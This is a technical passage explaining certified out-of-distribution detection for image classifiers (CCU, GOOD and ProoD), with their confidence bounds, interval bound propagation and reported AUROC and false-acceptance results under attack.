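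An operator with a list of known outliers, such as pictures that a filter must block, can compute the certificates before using the detector to see which pictures are certified against small alterations. The balls around the listed pictures cannot cover all possible outliers, because a ball of radius 0.01 fills at most about one part in 10⁵²¹⁹ of the box that contains all CIFAR-sized images.

Computing a certificate around each incoming image is less useful. If the detector accepts an image, the operator already knows that the bound over the ball around that image is at least t. If the detector rejects the image and the bound is below t, the detector would also have rejected any alteration of that image within the ball.

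The threshold must also accept in-distribution inputs. A classifier with the same confidence on every input cannot separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, but it gets an AUROC of 50% because each tie counts as half. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a stricter AUROC that counts ties as failures, which gives this classifier 0%. The two versions gave the same values for the networks in their paper.

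### CCU's bound on the density ratio

CCU, the model that uses two density estimates to mix a classifier's output with the uniform distribution, provided what Meinke and Hein describe as the first certificates of low confidence around an out-distribution point. Their Corollary 3.1 starts from the ratio r(x) = p_in(x)/p_out(x) and assumes the worst possible classifier, which gives one class 100%. Dividing the numerator and denominator of CCU's formula by λp_out(x) then gives

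$$\text{Conf}(x) \le \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,r(x)/\lambda}{1 + r(x)/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side increases with r(x), so an upper limit on the ratio over the whole ball also limits the confidence. The ball contains every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ R, where x₀ is the centre and d is the distance that CCU uses. By the triangle inequality, no point of the ball can be closer to an in-distribution component's centre μⱼ than d(x₀, μⱼ) − R, or farther from an out-distribution component's centre νₗ than d(x₀, νₗ) + R. Putting these extreme distances into the two mixtures gives an upper limit on the ratio:

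$$B(R) = \frac{\sum_j a_j \exp\!\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_j)-R,\,0\}^2 / 2\sigma_j^2\big)}{\sum_l b_l \exp\!\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2 / 2\theta_l^2\big)}$$

The maximum with zero keeps the distance term from becoming negative when the ball contains μⱼ. Replacing r(x) with B(R) in the confidence formula gives the certified bound. With ten classes and λ = 1, the bound is 10.9% for B(R) = 0.01, 55% for B(R) = 1 and 99.1% for B(R) = 100.

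The bound is usually higher than the true maximum because it treats the two densities separately. For example, if each density has one component centred at 0, with widths σ = 1 and θ = 2, and the ball is the interval from 4 to 6, the highest possible confidence is 10.4%, at x = 4. The certificate gives 15.1% because it combines the in-distribution density at 4 with the out-distribution density at 6, although no single point has both. If the out-distribution component were centred at 10, x = 4 would be both the closest point to the in-distribution centre and the farthest from the out-distribution centre, so the certificate would be exact. Meinke and Hein consider such arrangements unlikely in real data, so they expect the true maximum to be well below the bound.

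For CCU, Meinke and Hein also ran the calculation in reverse, choosing a confidence bound and solving for the largest radius at which it holds. This works because B(R) increases with R. With ten classes, a bound of 11% requires B(R) to be at most 0.0112. A solution exists only if the bound at the centre is low enough, which was true for every noise image they tried.

### The noise-ball experiment

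Meinke and Hein used this calculation to compare CCU with other detectors. For each training dataset, they drew 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each image on which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times the minimum possible, which is 11% with ten classes. In each ball, they searched for the input that each detector scored as most in-distribution, using 500 gradient steps from each of 50 random starts.

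The table compares the AUROC on ordinary uniform noise with the AUROC on the worst inputs that the search found, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 96.8 → 0.0 | 93.3 → 0.1 | 96.8 → 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 → 0.0 | 94.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 → 0.0 | 99.1 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| ACET | 100.0 → 99.9 | 100.0 → 95.8 | 100.0 → 96.5 |
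| CCU | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

Uniform noise should be one of the easiest outliers to detect, and most methods detected it almost perfectly. But for ordinary training, Mahalanobis detection and outlier exposure, each of the 200 balls contained an input that scored as more in-distribution than the median genuine image. ACET, which trains on perturbed outliers, was much more robust.

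CCU could not do badly in this test, because its own certificate determined the size of every ball and its distance determined the shape. The results show that other detectors fail in regions where CCU has a guarantee, but they don't show how CCU compares in regions defined by another method. CCU's 100% AUROC for CIFAR-10 also depends partly on the search. If every ball contained a point with exactly 11% confidence, the AUROC would be 94.7%, since 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have confidence below 11%. The certificate guarantees that lower figure, which is still far above the results for outlier exposure and Mahalanobis detection.

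The balls were large, and some of the worst inputs were quite far from the original noise, so the balls might contain inputs that are not outliers. Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contained a training or test image, but a ball could still contain other recognisable pictures of cats or trucks.

A second version of ACET shows how much the shape of the balls matters. Meinke and Hein trained it on uniform noise with l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Its AUROC in the test was only 35.9% for CIFAR-10, 14.6% for CIFAR-100 and 5.4% for SVHN, even though this training would seem to prepare it better for attacks around noise than training on small photographs. They attribute the low scores to CCU's balls being large and overlapping little with the l∞ balls used in training.

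### Why CCU says little about l∞ balls

CCU measures distance by

$$d(x,y) = \big\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\big\|_2,$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images, with very small eigenvalues raised to a millionth of the largest. A ball in this distance is an ellipsoid, long in directions where the images vary a lot and short where they vary little. An l∞ ball is a cube. To get a guarantee for the cube from CCU's certificate, one has to find an ellipsoid that contains it.

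The corners of a cube with radius ε in n dimensions are at a Euclidean distance of ε√n from the centre. For CIFAR images and ε = 0.01, this is 0.55. In the direction of least variation, CCU's distance is the Euclidean distance divided by √v_min, where v_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C. An ellipsoid of radius

$$R = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{v_{\min}}}$$

is therefore always large enough.

The appendix of the GOOD paper instead multiplies n by the largest eigenvalue of C, but the correct factor is the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹, which equals 1/v_min. If C is diagonal in two dimensions, with entries 1 and 0.01, and ε = 0.1, a corner of the square is at a CCU distance of √(0.1²/1 + 0.1²/0.01), or 1.005. The printed formula gives a radius of 0.14, which does not reach the corner, while the correct formula gives 1.41. A certificate computed with the printed radius would be unsound because it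 would not cover the whole square.

Correcting the formula is unlikely to make CCU's guarantees more useful. A value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the eigenvalues of C for CIFAR images sum to at most about 768. If v_min is at its floor, a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, then 1/v_min is at least about 1,300, so the correct radius is larger than the printed one and the bound on the confidence is weaker.

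Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 50 and the smallest is at the floor. The ellipsoid around a cube of radius 0.01 then has a radius of about 78. Training images are typically within about 55 of their mean, so such an ellipsoid around an ordinary photograph would reach well into the in-distribution data. The terms d(x₀, μⱼ) − R in the certificate would often be negative and count as zero, which puts the in-distribution density at its peak and the confidence bound close to 100%.

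Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the bounds were uninformative even on uniform noise, where they exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image. For CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, CCU's guaranteed AUROC on noise was therefore 0%, while its adversarial AUROC was 100%. They attribute the missing guarantee on noise to the mismatch between the two kinds of ball, not to poor behaviour by CCU. Attacks on CCU do succeed for outliers closer to the training data.

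### Interval bound propagation

GOOD and ProoD calculate their certificates directly for l∞ balls, using interval bound propagation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this simple technique could be used to train large classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to in-distribution images. GOOD and ProoD apply it to out-distribution points instead.

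The calculation starts with an interval for every pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, cut off at 0 and 1 so that it contains only valid images. It then finds an interval for every unit in the next layer, and so on to the output. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies the ReLU function σ. Let W₊ contain the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W₋ the negative ones. If the inputs lie between z̲ and z̄, the outputs lie between

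$$\underline{h} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\underline{z} + W_-\,\bar{z} + b\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{h} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\bar{z} + W_-\,\underline{z} + b\big).$$

A unit's upper limit is its value when its positively weighted inputs are as high as possible and its negatively weighted inputs are as low as possible. Its lower limit is the value with these reversed. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both limits keeps them valid. Each layer's limits are valid if the previous layer's are, so the final bound is sound.

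These formulas are from the ProoD paper by Meinke and colleagues. The printed formula for the lower limit in the GOOD paper mistakenly uses z̄ instead of z̲ for the positive weights. For a unit that copies an input between 0.4 and 0.6, this formula would give a lower limit of 0.6, although the unit can output 0.4.

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes the intervals for a layer as a box with sides parallel to the axes. Calculating all the boxes takes about as much computation as running two images through the network, whereas the attacks on GOOD took hundreds of gradient steps from several starting points for each image.

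### GOOD's bound on differences between logits

GOOD turns the intervals of the last hidden layer into a limit on confidence. The probability of class k depends only on its leads over the other classes and increases with each lead. If D_kl is an upper limit on the lead of class k over class l throughout the ball, the softmax formula gives

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{Conf}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad D_{kk} = 0.$$

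Let w_k and c_k be the weights and the constant that produce logit k from the last hidden layer. The lead of class k over class l is a weighted sum of the same hidden units, with weights w_k − w_l, so the interval rule gives

$$D_{kl} = (w_k - w_l)_+\cdot\bar{h} + (w_k - w_l)_-\cdot\underline{h} + c_k - c_l.$$

Subtracting the weights before applying the limits gives a better bound than bounding each logit separately. Suppose two logits both equal 10h, where h can be anything from 0 to 1. The difference of their weights is zero, so the formula gives D = 0, which is correct because the logits are always equal. Separate bounds would allow a lead of 10, with one logit at 10 and the other at 0.

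If every lead has the same limit, the chimpanzee's bound of 22.7% means that limit is slightly below 1, which requires very tight control over the logits throughout the ball. A limit of 10 would give a bound of 99.96%. Without suitable training, a network's limits are usually so large that the bound is indistinguishable from 100%.

#### A small network with a loose bound

The following network with two classes shows how an interval bound can exceed the true maximum. The input is x = (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1. There are two hidden units,

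$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

and the lead of the first class over the second is 5(h₁ + h₂). At the centre, both units are zero and the confidence is 50%, the minimum for two classes.

In the ball, x₁ and x₂ each range from 0.4 to 0.6, so each hidden unit can be between 0 and 0.2. Interval bound propagation adds the two upper limits to get a lead of 5 × 0.4 = 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 88%.

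However, h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive, because h₁ requires x₁ to be larger than x₂ and h₂ requires the reverse. The true maximum lead is therefore 5 × 0.2 = 1, at (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), which gives a maximum confidence of 73%. A detector with a threshold of 80% would reject every input in the ball, but the interval bound cannot prove this.

The method loses this information because a box records the range of each unit but not which combinations of values are possible. Treating the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁ separately would give the exact answer here, since each case fixes one hidden unit at zero. But the number of cases can double with every additional unit that may be on or off, so this quickly becomes impractical in a large network. Halving the radius to 0.05 lowers the interval bound to 73% and the true maximum to 62%, so the proof succeeds at the 80% threshold but covers a smaller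 ball.

#### Depth and training

The excess can grow from layer to layer. For example, a layer can map the pair (u, v) to ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2), with constants that keep the units positive so that ReLU changes nothing. Applying this operation twice restores the original pair, but each application makes the intervals √2 times wider. After ten layers, they are 32 times as wide as the actual range of values. Meinke and colleagues say that this kind of looseness restricts GOOD to fairly shallow networks.

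Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but found that a network can adapt until they become tight if the training loss includes them. In the small network, for example, training could reduce the factor from 5 to 2. The certified lead would then be 0.8 and the certified confidence 69%, which is below the 80% threshold even though the bounds would still be loose.

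This also explains why networks are difficult to certify after ordinary or even adversarial training. An ACET model may have low confidence throughout a ball, but its training does not encourage weights that give narrow intervals. Its guaranteed AUROC with interval bounds was 0% on every outlier dataset that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, although strong attacks often failed against it.

### ProoD's bound on a separate discriminator

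ProoD avoids passing intervals through the classifier. Its discriminator's probability s(x) that the input is in-distribution decides how much weight the classifier gets, and the uniform distribution gets the rest. The classifier's own probabilities can never exceed 1, so the final confidence is at most s(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. This limit increases with s(x), and taking the maximum over the ball gives

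$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{Conf}(x') \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x').$$

Since s increases with the discriminator's output g, any upper limit on g gives an upper limit on s. ProoD computes the limit on g by interval bound propagation. With ten classes, an upper limit of 0 on g gives a certificate of 55%, a limit of −2 gives 20.7%, and a limit of −5 gives 10.6%.

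CCU's confidence bound has the same form as ProoD's, with s = B/(λ + B). For example, B = 1 and λ = 1 give s = 50% and a bound of 55%. Both methods allow for the worst possible classifier and limit its weight. They calculate this limit differently, so they can handle balls of different shapes.

#### Why the classifier is unrestricted

The proof assumes only that the classifier's probabilities do not exceed 1. The classifier can have any depth or architecture because the proof does not propagate intervals through its layers. ProoD uses standard residual networks with 18 or 50 layers as classifiers and a discriminator with only five convolutional and fully connected layers. A user can also attach a certified discriminator to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. As with CCU, the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

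ProoD also needs only one limit, the one on g, whatever the number of classes. GOOD needs one for each ordered pair of different classes, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for 100.

The disadvantage is that the certificate does not account for low confidence in the classifier itself. The two-class network above has a true maximum confidence of 73% in the ball. If a discriminator gives s = 20% throughout the ball, ProoD's certificate is 60%, but the combined confidence never exceeds 54.6%. The certificate would still be 60% if the classifier gave equal probabilities everywhere in the ball.

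#### The ceiling on in-distribution confidence

The inequality between confidence and s(x) also applies to in-distribution inputs. With ten classes, an in-distribution image with s = 50% cannot have a final confidence above 55%, even if the classifier's own confidence is 100%. ProoD therefore needs a discriminator that gives in-distribution images a clearly higher s than any point in the balls around outliers. A certified upper bound of 20% on an outlier's confidence is not much use if many in-distribution images also have confidence below 20%.

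Meinke and colleagues adjust this balance by adding a constant Δ to g for every input. Without the shift, an outlier whose upper limit on g is −2 has a certificate of 20.7%, and a genuine image with g = 0 can have a confidence of at most 55%. With Δ = 3, these values rise to 75.8% and 95.7%. The shift gives the classifier more influence on both inputs, so a confident classifier can assign high confidence to the genuine image, but the guarantee for the outlier becomes much weaker.

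The shift can also be interpreted as a change in the assumed ratio of in-distribution inputs to outliers. If the discriminator's probabilities were exactly right for one ratio, adding Δ would make them right for a ratio e^Δ times as large. ProoD trains its discriminator as if the two were equally common, so a shift of 3 corresponds to about 20 in-distribution inputs for every outlier, which is closer to what many detectors would encounter in ordinary use.

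## Experiments with networks trained for certificates

GOOD (2020) and ProoD (2021, revised in 2022) include their interval bounds in the training loss, because without suitable training the certified confidence is practically always 100%. The results depend on the task and the measure. GOOD's guarantees are almost perfect for house numbers, while ProoD's guarantees put practically no limit on how many altered outliers a working detector accepts.

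### How GOOD trains on its own bound

Like outlier exposure, GOOD adds a penalty on auxiliary outliers to the usual classification loss. The penalty applies to a bound over the whole ball around each outlier. Minimising the confidence bound itself caused numerical problems, because the limits D_kl on the leads between logits are enormous at the start of training. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use only the largest of these limits, D, and dampen it with a logarithm:

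$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \log\Big(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\Big), \qquad D = \max_{k,l} D_{kl}$$

The confidence in the ball is at most e^D/K, so with ten classes (K = 10), D = 0.5 guarantees a confidence of at most 16.5%. The penalty is zero only if D is zero, which means all the logits are equal everywhere in the ball. At D = 1,000, the penalty is only 13.1.

The logarithm limits the gradient of the loss as well as its size. This addresses an objection from a reviewer of the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who said that only the gradient matters in training. Suppose D is proportional to some weight w in the network. D then changes with w at a rate of D/w, which is huge when D is huge, while the damped penalty changes at a rate of about 2/w however large D is.

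Even with damping, adding the full penalty at once made the network collapse to equal probabilities for every input, and it never recovered. For house numbers and CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore started from a network already trained with CEDA, a method related to outlier exposure, and trained it for 900 passes through the data. They gradually raised the radius ε until pass 204 and the weight of the penalty until pass 298.

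The auxiliary outliers, 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, caused another problem. The researchers had removed the CIFAR images, which come from the same collection, but other pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes remained. A network cannot give low confidence everywhere near an unlabelled photograph of a dog without also losing confidence on the labelled dogs.

The quantile version of GOOD reduces this conflict. It sorts the 128 outliers in each training batch by their penalty over the ball. GOOD80 applies that penalty to the 102 outliers where it is lowest and penalizes the other 26 only at the image itself. GOOD100 applies the penalty over the ball to all 128. Because the sorting relies on the network's own bounds, GOOD80 can also exempt genuine outliers from the penalty over the ball merely because they are hard to certify.

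### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

The table shows GOOD's 2020 results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at radius 0.01, in percent.

| Version | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD95 | 90.4 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

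Every increase in the guaranteed AUROC came with a lower clean AUROC. GOOD100 detected unaltered CIFAR-100 images much worse than an ordinarily trained network, which reached an AUROC of 84.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered GOOD80 arguably the best compromise.

The training lowered the certified bounds partly by making the network less confident on all inputs. Between GOOD0 and GOOD95, the average certified upper bound on confidence for CIFAR-100 images fell from 100% to 52.0%, while the average confidence on in-distribution CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.0% to 53.1%.

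Accuracy hardly changed, which is unusual for certified training. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to certify the predicted class around in-distribution images, and their CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.2% at a slightly smaller radius (2/255). Their task is harder because the network has to be both correct and stable around the images it classifies, whereas GOOD only has to keep its confidence low around outliers. GOOD's 90% accuracy is high only for its architecture, a plain eight-layer network, since a standard residual network reaches about 95%.

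### House numbers, digits and letters

GOOD100's guarantees were much stronger on some other tasks than on CIFAR-10, and much weaker on others. The table shows its AUROCs, in percent, from the same 2020 experiments.

| In-distribution | Outliers | Radius | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| House numbers | Classrooms | 0.03 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
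| Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

The network trained on house numbers had an average confidence of 91.5% on genuine images, while the certified upper bound on its confidence averaged only 16.7% on CIFAR-100 images. Few auxiliary images look like house numbers, so the network could be flat around nearly all of them without losing confidence on its own classes. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than after ordinary training.

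By contrast, GOOD100 had low confidence on unaltered letters, although its training had not included any. Its confidence averaged 27.1% on letters and 98.4% on digits. On the same letters, outlier exposure averaged 87.9% and ACET, which trains on attacked outliers, averaged 75.0%. However, GOOD100's average certified bound on letters was 99.2%, so the proofs guarantee almost none of this low confidence.

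The true worst-case AUROC for letters lies between 3.3% and 53.8%. The attacks often succeeded, so the network is vulnerable, but the gap between the two figures could come from either loose bounds or weak attacks. Good certificates are possible at a radius of 0.3, since the same network had a guaranteed AUROC of 99.4% on grey photographs at that radius. Letters are made of the same strokes as digits, and a bound that must cover every combination of small changes cannot easily separate the two.

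Another reviewer asked about larger radii. Changes to an outlier can be visible, since a visibly altered chimpanzee is still not a cat or a truck. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested larger radii without retraining the networks. For house numbers, doubling the radius from 0.03 to 0.06 reduced the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 97.3% to 80.6%. For GOOD80 on CIFAR-10, tripling the radius from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced it from 42.3% to 32.6%.

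### ProoD's two training stages

Meinke and colleagues ran GOOD's code on CIFAR-100 with the settings for CIFAR-10, and the resulting networks had an accuracy below 25%. Other settings might work better, but GOOD's penalty depends on the largest of 9,900 limits when there are 100 classes, and its training was already delicate with ten classes.

ProoD avoids this by certifying only its discriminator, the small network that estimates whether an input is in-distribution. In the first stage, the researchers train the discriminator's output g with the loss

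$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\bar g(z)})\big],$$

where ḡ(z) is the interval bound on g over the ball around the outlier z. The loss is low when g is high on genuine images and ḡ is low on outliers. This stage also raises ε gradually, but it was far more stable than GOOD's training. It took about 16 hours on one graphics card for the CIFAR datasets.

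In the second stage, the researchers add the constant Δ to g, freeze the discriminator, and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to ProoD's final probabilities. They do not train Δ, because training would keep raising it until the guarantees disappeared. A higher Δ allows the classifier to be more confident on genuine images, and the classifier can reduce the outlier loss by itself.

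Instead, they tried whole-number values of Δ from 0 to 6 and measured each version on held-out images from the auxiliary collection. Among the versions with a higher clean AUROC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. If no version qualified, they chose the one with the highest clean AUROC. This gave Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals.

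Attaching the discriminator to an already trained classifier instead lowered the guarantee from 46.1% to 44.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and from 57.5% to 50.1% on Restricted ImageNet against flowers.

### What ProoD achieved

The table shows ProoD's results, in percent, at radius 0.01 from the 2022 revision of the paper. The last column shows the guaranteed AUROC when the discriminator's output is the detection score.

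| In-distribution | Accuracy | Outliers | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99 | House numbers | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16 | House numbers | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.25 | Flowers | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 76.8 |
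| Restricted ImageNet | 97.25 | Cars | 99.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 86.9 |

ProoD's accuracy and clean AUROC were close to those of outlier exposure, so the guarantees reduced neither by much. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was well above the 87.4% of a GOOD80 network that Meinke and colleagues retrained with the same auxiliary images. They describe the Restricted ImageNet results as the first worst-case guarantees of this kind on high-resolution images. Flowers were harder out-of-distribution inputs than cars, probably because many of the insect photographs in Restricted ImageNet also show flowers.

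#### Values below 50%

As with GOOD80, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% applies to outliers at the worst points the proof allows, not ordinary ones. Outlier exposure has a clean AUROC of 91.1% on the same task but falls below 1% under attack, so ProoD offers some resistance. However, a constant score would get 50%, so the guarantee is useful only because ProoD also has a clean AUROC of 89.8%.

The 17.3% for CIFAR-100 is much weaker. At the worst points in the balls around them, CIFAR-10 images receive higher confidence than CIFAR-100 images in about 83% of comparisons.

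ProoD's guaranteed AUROC cannot exceed that of its discriminator. The same formula, which increases with the discriminator's probability s, gives both the upper limit on a genuine image's confidence and the certificate for an outlier. If the genuine image's confidence exceeds the certificate, its s must therefore exceed the upper limit on s in the outlier's ball. So every pair that counts as a success for ProoD also counts as one for the discriminator.

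ProoD usually stays well below this ceiling because its final confidence also cannot exceed the classifier's own confidence. If g is at most −2 around an outlier, then with Δ = 5 and 100 classes, the certified upper bound on confidence is 95.3%. Only in-distribution images with confidence above that bound count as successes, and a CIFAR-100 classifier with 77% accuracy is often less confident than that.

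Meinke and colleagues tested ten discriminator architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUROC.

#### The gap between attacks and proofs

In ProoD's main tests, the adversarial and guaranteed AUROCs differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The true worst-case AUROC lies between them, so a stronger attack could lower the adversarial AUROC by at most 1.4 points, and a better proof technique could raise the guaranteed AUROC by at most the same amount. Improving the worst case itself would require training a different network.

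The small gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUROC depends on the classifier being easy to fool. The proof assumes that the classifier gives one class 100% confidence, and the attacks evidently came close to this. When Meinke and colleagues attached the discriminator to a classifier trained on attacked images, the adversarial AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 75.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%.

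The gap was also large for uniform noise, where the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD had an adversarial AUROC of 94.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would narrow the gap. The classifier may also be harder to fool near noise than the proof can show.

The results for GOOD show that an attack can be misleading without a proof. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein had published their trained networks, and Meinke and colleagues attacked GOOD80 again for the ProoD paper. They measured an adversarial AUROC of 63.9% against CIFAR-100, although the original attacks had reduced it to 48.2%. The test images may have differed, but the clean AUROCs were less than two points apart, so the later attacks must have missed many high-confidence images. The guaranteed AUROC was nearly the same in both evaluations, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

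### False acceptance under attack

The guarantees fail in practice once the detector has a threshold. In an appendix, Meinke and colleagues report the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images. The table shows some of these rates, in percent. The guaranteed rate is an upper limit on the worst case, so lower is better, and a limit of 100% guarantees nothing.

| Detector | In-distribution | Outliers | Clean | Under attack | Guaranteed |
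|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GOOD80, retrained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProoD's discriminator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
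| ProoD's discriminator | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 59.2 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

At this threshold, the attacks got ProoD to accept almost every outlier, so loose proofs do not explain its uninformative bounds. ProoD offers practically no more protection here than outlier exposure. The discriminator alone has informative bounds, but it accepts 83.9% of even unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

A guaranteed false acceptance rate of 100% can occur alongside a respectable guaranteed AUROC, as an example with the 20 invented in-distribution images from the first section shows. Ten of them have 99% confidence, five have 90%, four have 70% and one has 40%, so a threshold of 70% accepts 95% of them. Suppose that four outliers have certified bounds of 95%, 80%, 75% and 72%. All four bounds are above the threshold, so the guaranteed false acceptance rate is 100%. But ten of the in-distribution images have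 confidence above the 95% bound, and 15 have confidence above each of the other three, so the guaranteed AUROC is 55/80, or 68.8%.

If the operator raised the threshold to 90%, the detector would be certain to reject three of the four outliers, but it would also reject a quarter of the genuine images.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let A be the guaranteed AUROC and F the guaranteed false acceptance rate. An outlier whose bound is at or above the threshold loses to at most 95% of the genuine images, and any other outlier loses to at most all of them. So A is at most (1 − F) + 0.95F, which gives

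$$F \le 20\,(1 - A).$$

If the guaranteed AUROC is 95% or less, every outlier may be accepted. Above 95%, some outliers must be certified below the threshold. GOOD100 trained on house numbers reaches this range. Its guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-100 means that at most 54% of those images can be accepted, and its 98.9% on classrooms means at most 22%. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can give informative bounds on this rate. That fits the classifiers they tested, but it is too broad a claim for every task.

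### Outliers unlike those in training

The main objection in the reviews of the GOOD paper was that the outliers used in training may not represent the ones a system meets later. Ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images, but outliers can come from anywhere. The reviewer who raised this also found the phrase "worst case" misleading, because the guarantees cover only balls around specific outliers. Since GOOD could in principle have had no robustness on a new dataset, the reviewer found it remarkable that it had some, and raised the paper's score from 5 to 8 after the researchers replied.

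A certificate for a new outlier is as valid as one for a training outlier, because the interval calculation is done separately for each image. The upper bound on confidence might not be as low for new outliers, however. The following table shows ProoD's guaranteed AUROC, in percent, on several kinds of outliers. The first row uses new images from OpenImages, the auxiliary dataset used to train ProoD.

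| Outliers | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 47.7 | 18.6 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 46.1 | 17.3 |
| House numbers | 53.3 | 19.7 |
| Classrooms | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Cropped scenes (LSUN) | 82.2 | 28.5 |
| Smooth noise | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| Uniform noise | 35.0 | 12.1 |

The guarantees were about as strong on unfamiliar photographs as on new images from the auxiliary collection, and sometimes much stronger. The values for CIFAR-100 were just as low on OpenImages, so poor transfer is not the main reason they were low.

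GOOD's results for house numbers agree with this. The guaranteed AUROC was 98.9% on photographs from ImageNet, compared with 96.8% on held-out images from the collection that supplied GOOD's auxiliary images. It was 97.3% on CIFAR-100, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because CIFAR-100 was part of that collection.

Transfer was much worse for smooth noise, even though people would never mistake it for a house number. The researchers make this noise by blurring random pixels and stretching the result to the full range of brightness. On it, GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUROC of only 73.5% and a clean AUROC of 96.7%, while GOOD80 had a guaranteed AUROC of 3.9%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house numbers and blurred noise have similarly smooth features.

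ProoD's discriminator for CIFAR-100 failed on smooth noise even without an attack. Its clean AUROC was 29.6%, so it usually rated the noise as more in-distribution than CIFAR-100 photographs. When Meinke and colleagues trained it with Tiny Images instead of OpenImages, the AUROC rose to 67.2%. The choice of auxiliary images can therefore determine whether the discriminator detects such noise well enough for a certificate to be useful.

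Certificates around photographs do not cover images of blurred noise, because no small change turns a photograph into blurred noise. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), which tests GOOD and other detectors, argues more generally that robustness to small perturbations is poor evidence of robustness to other types of outliers.

### Work since 2022

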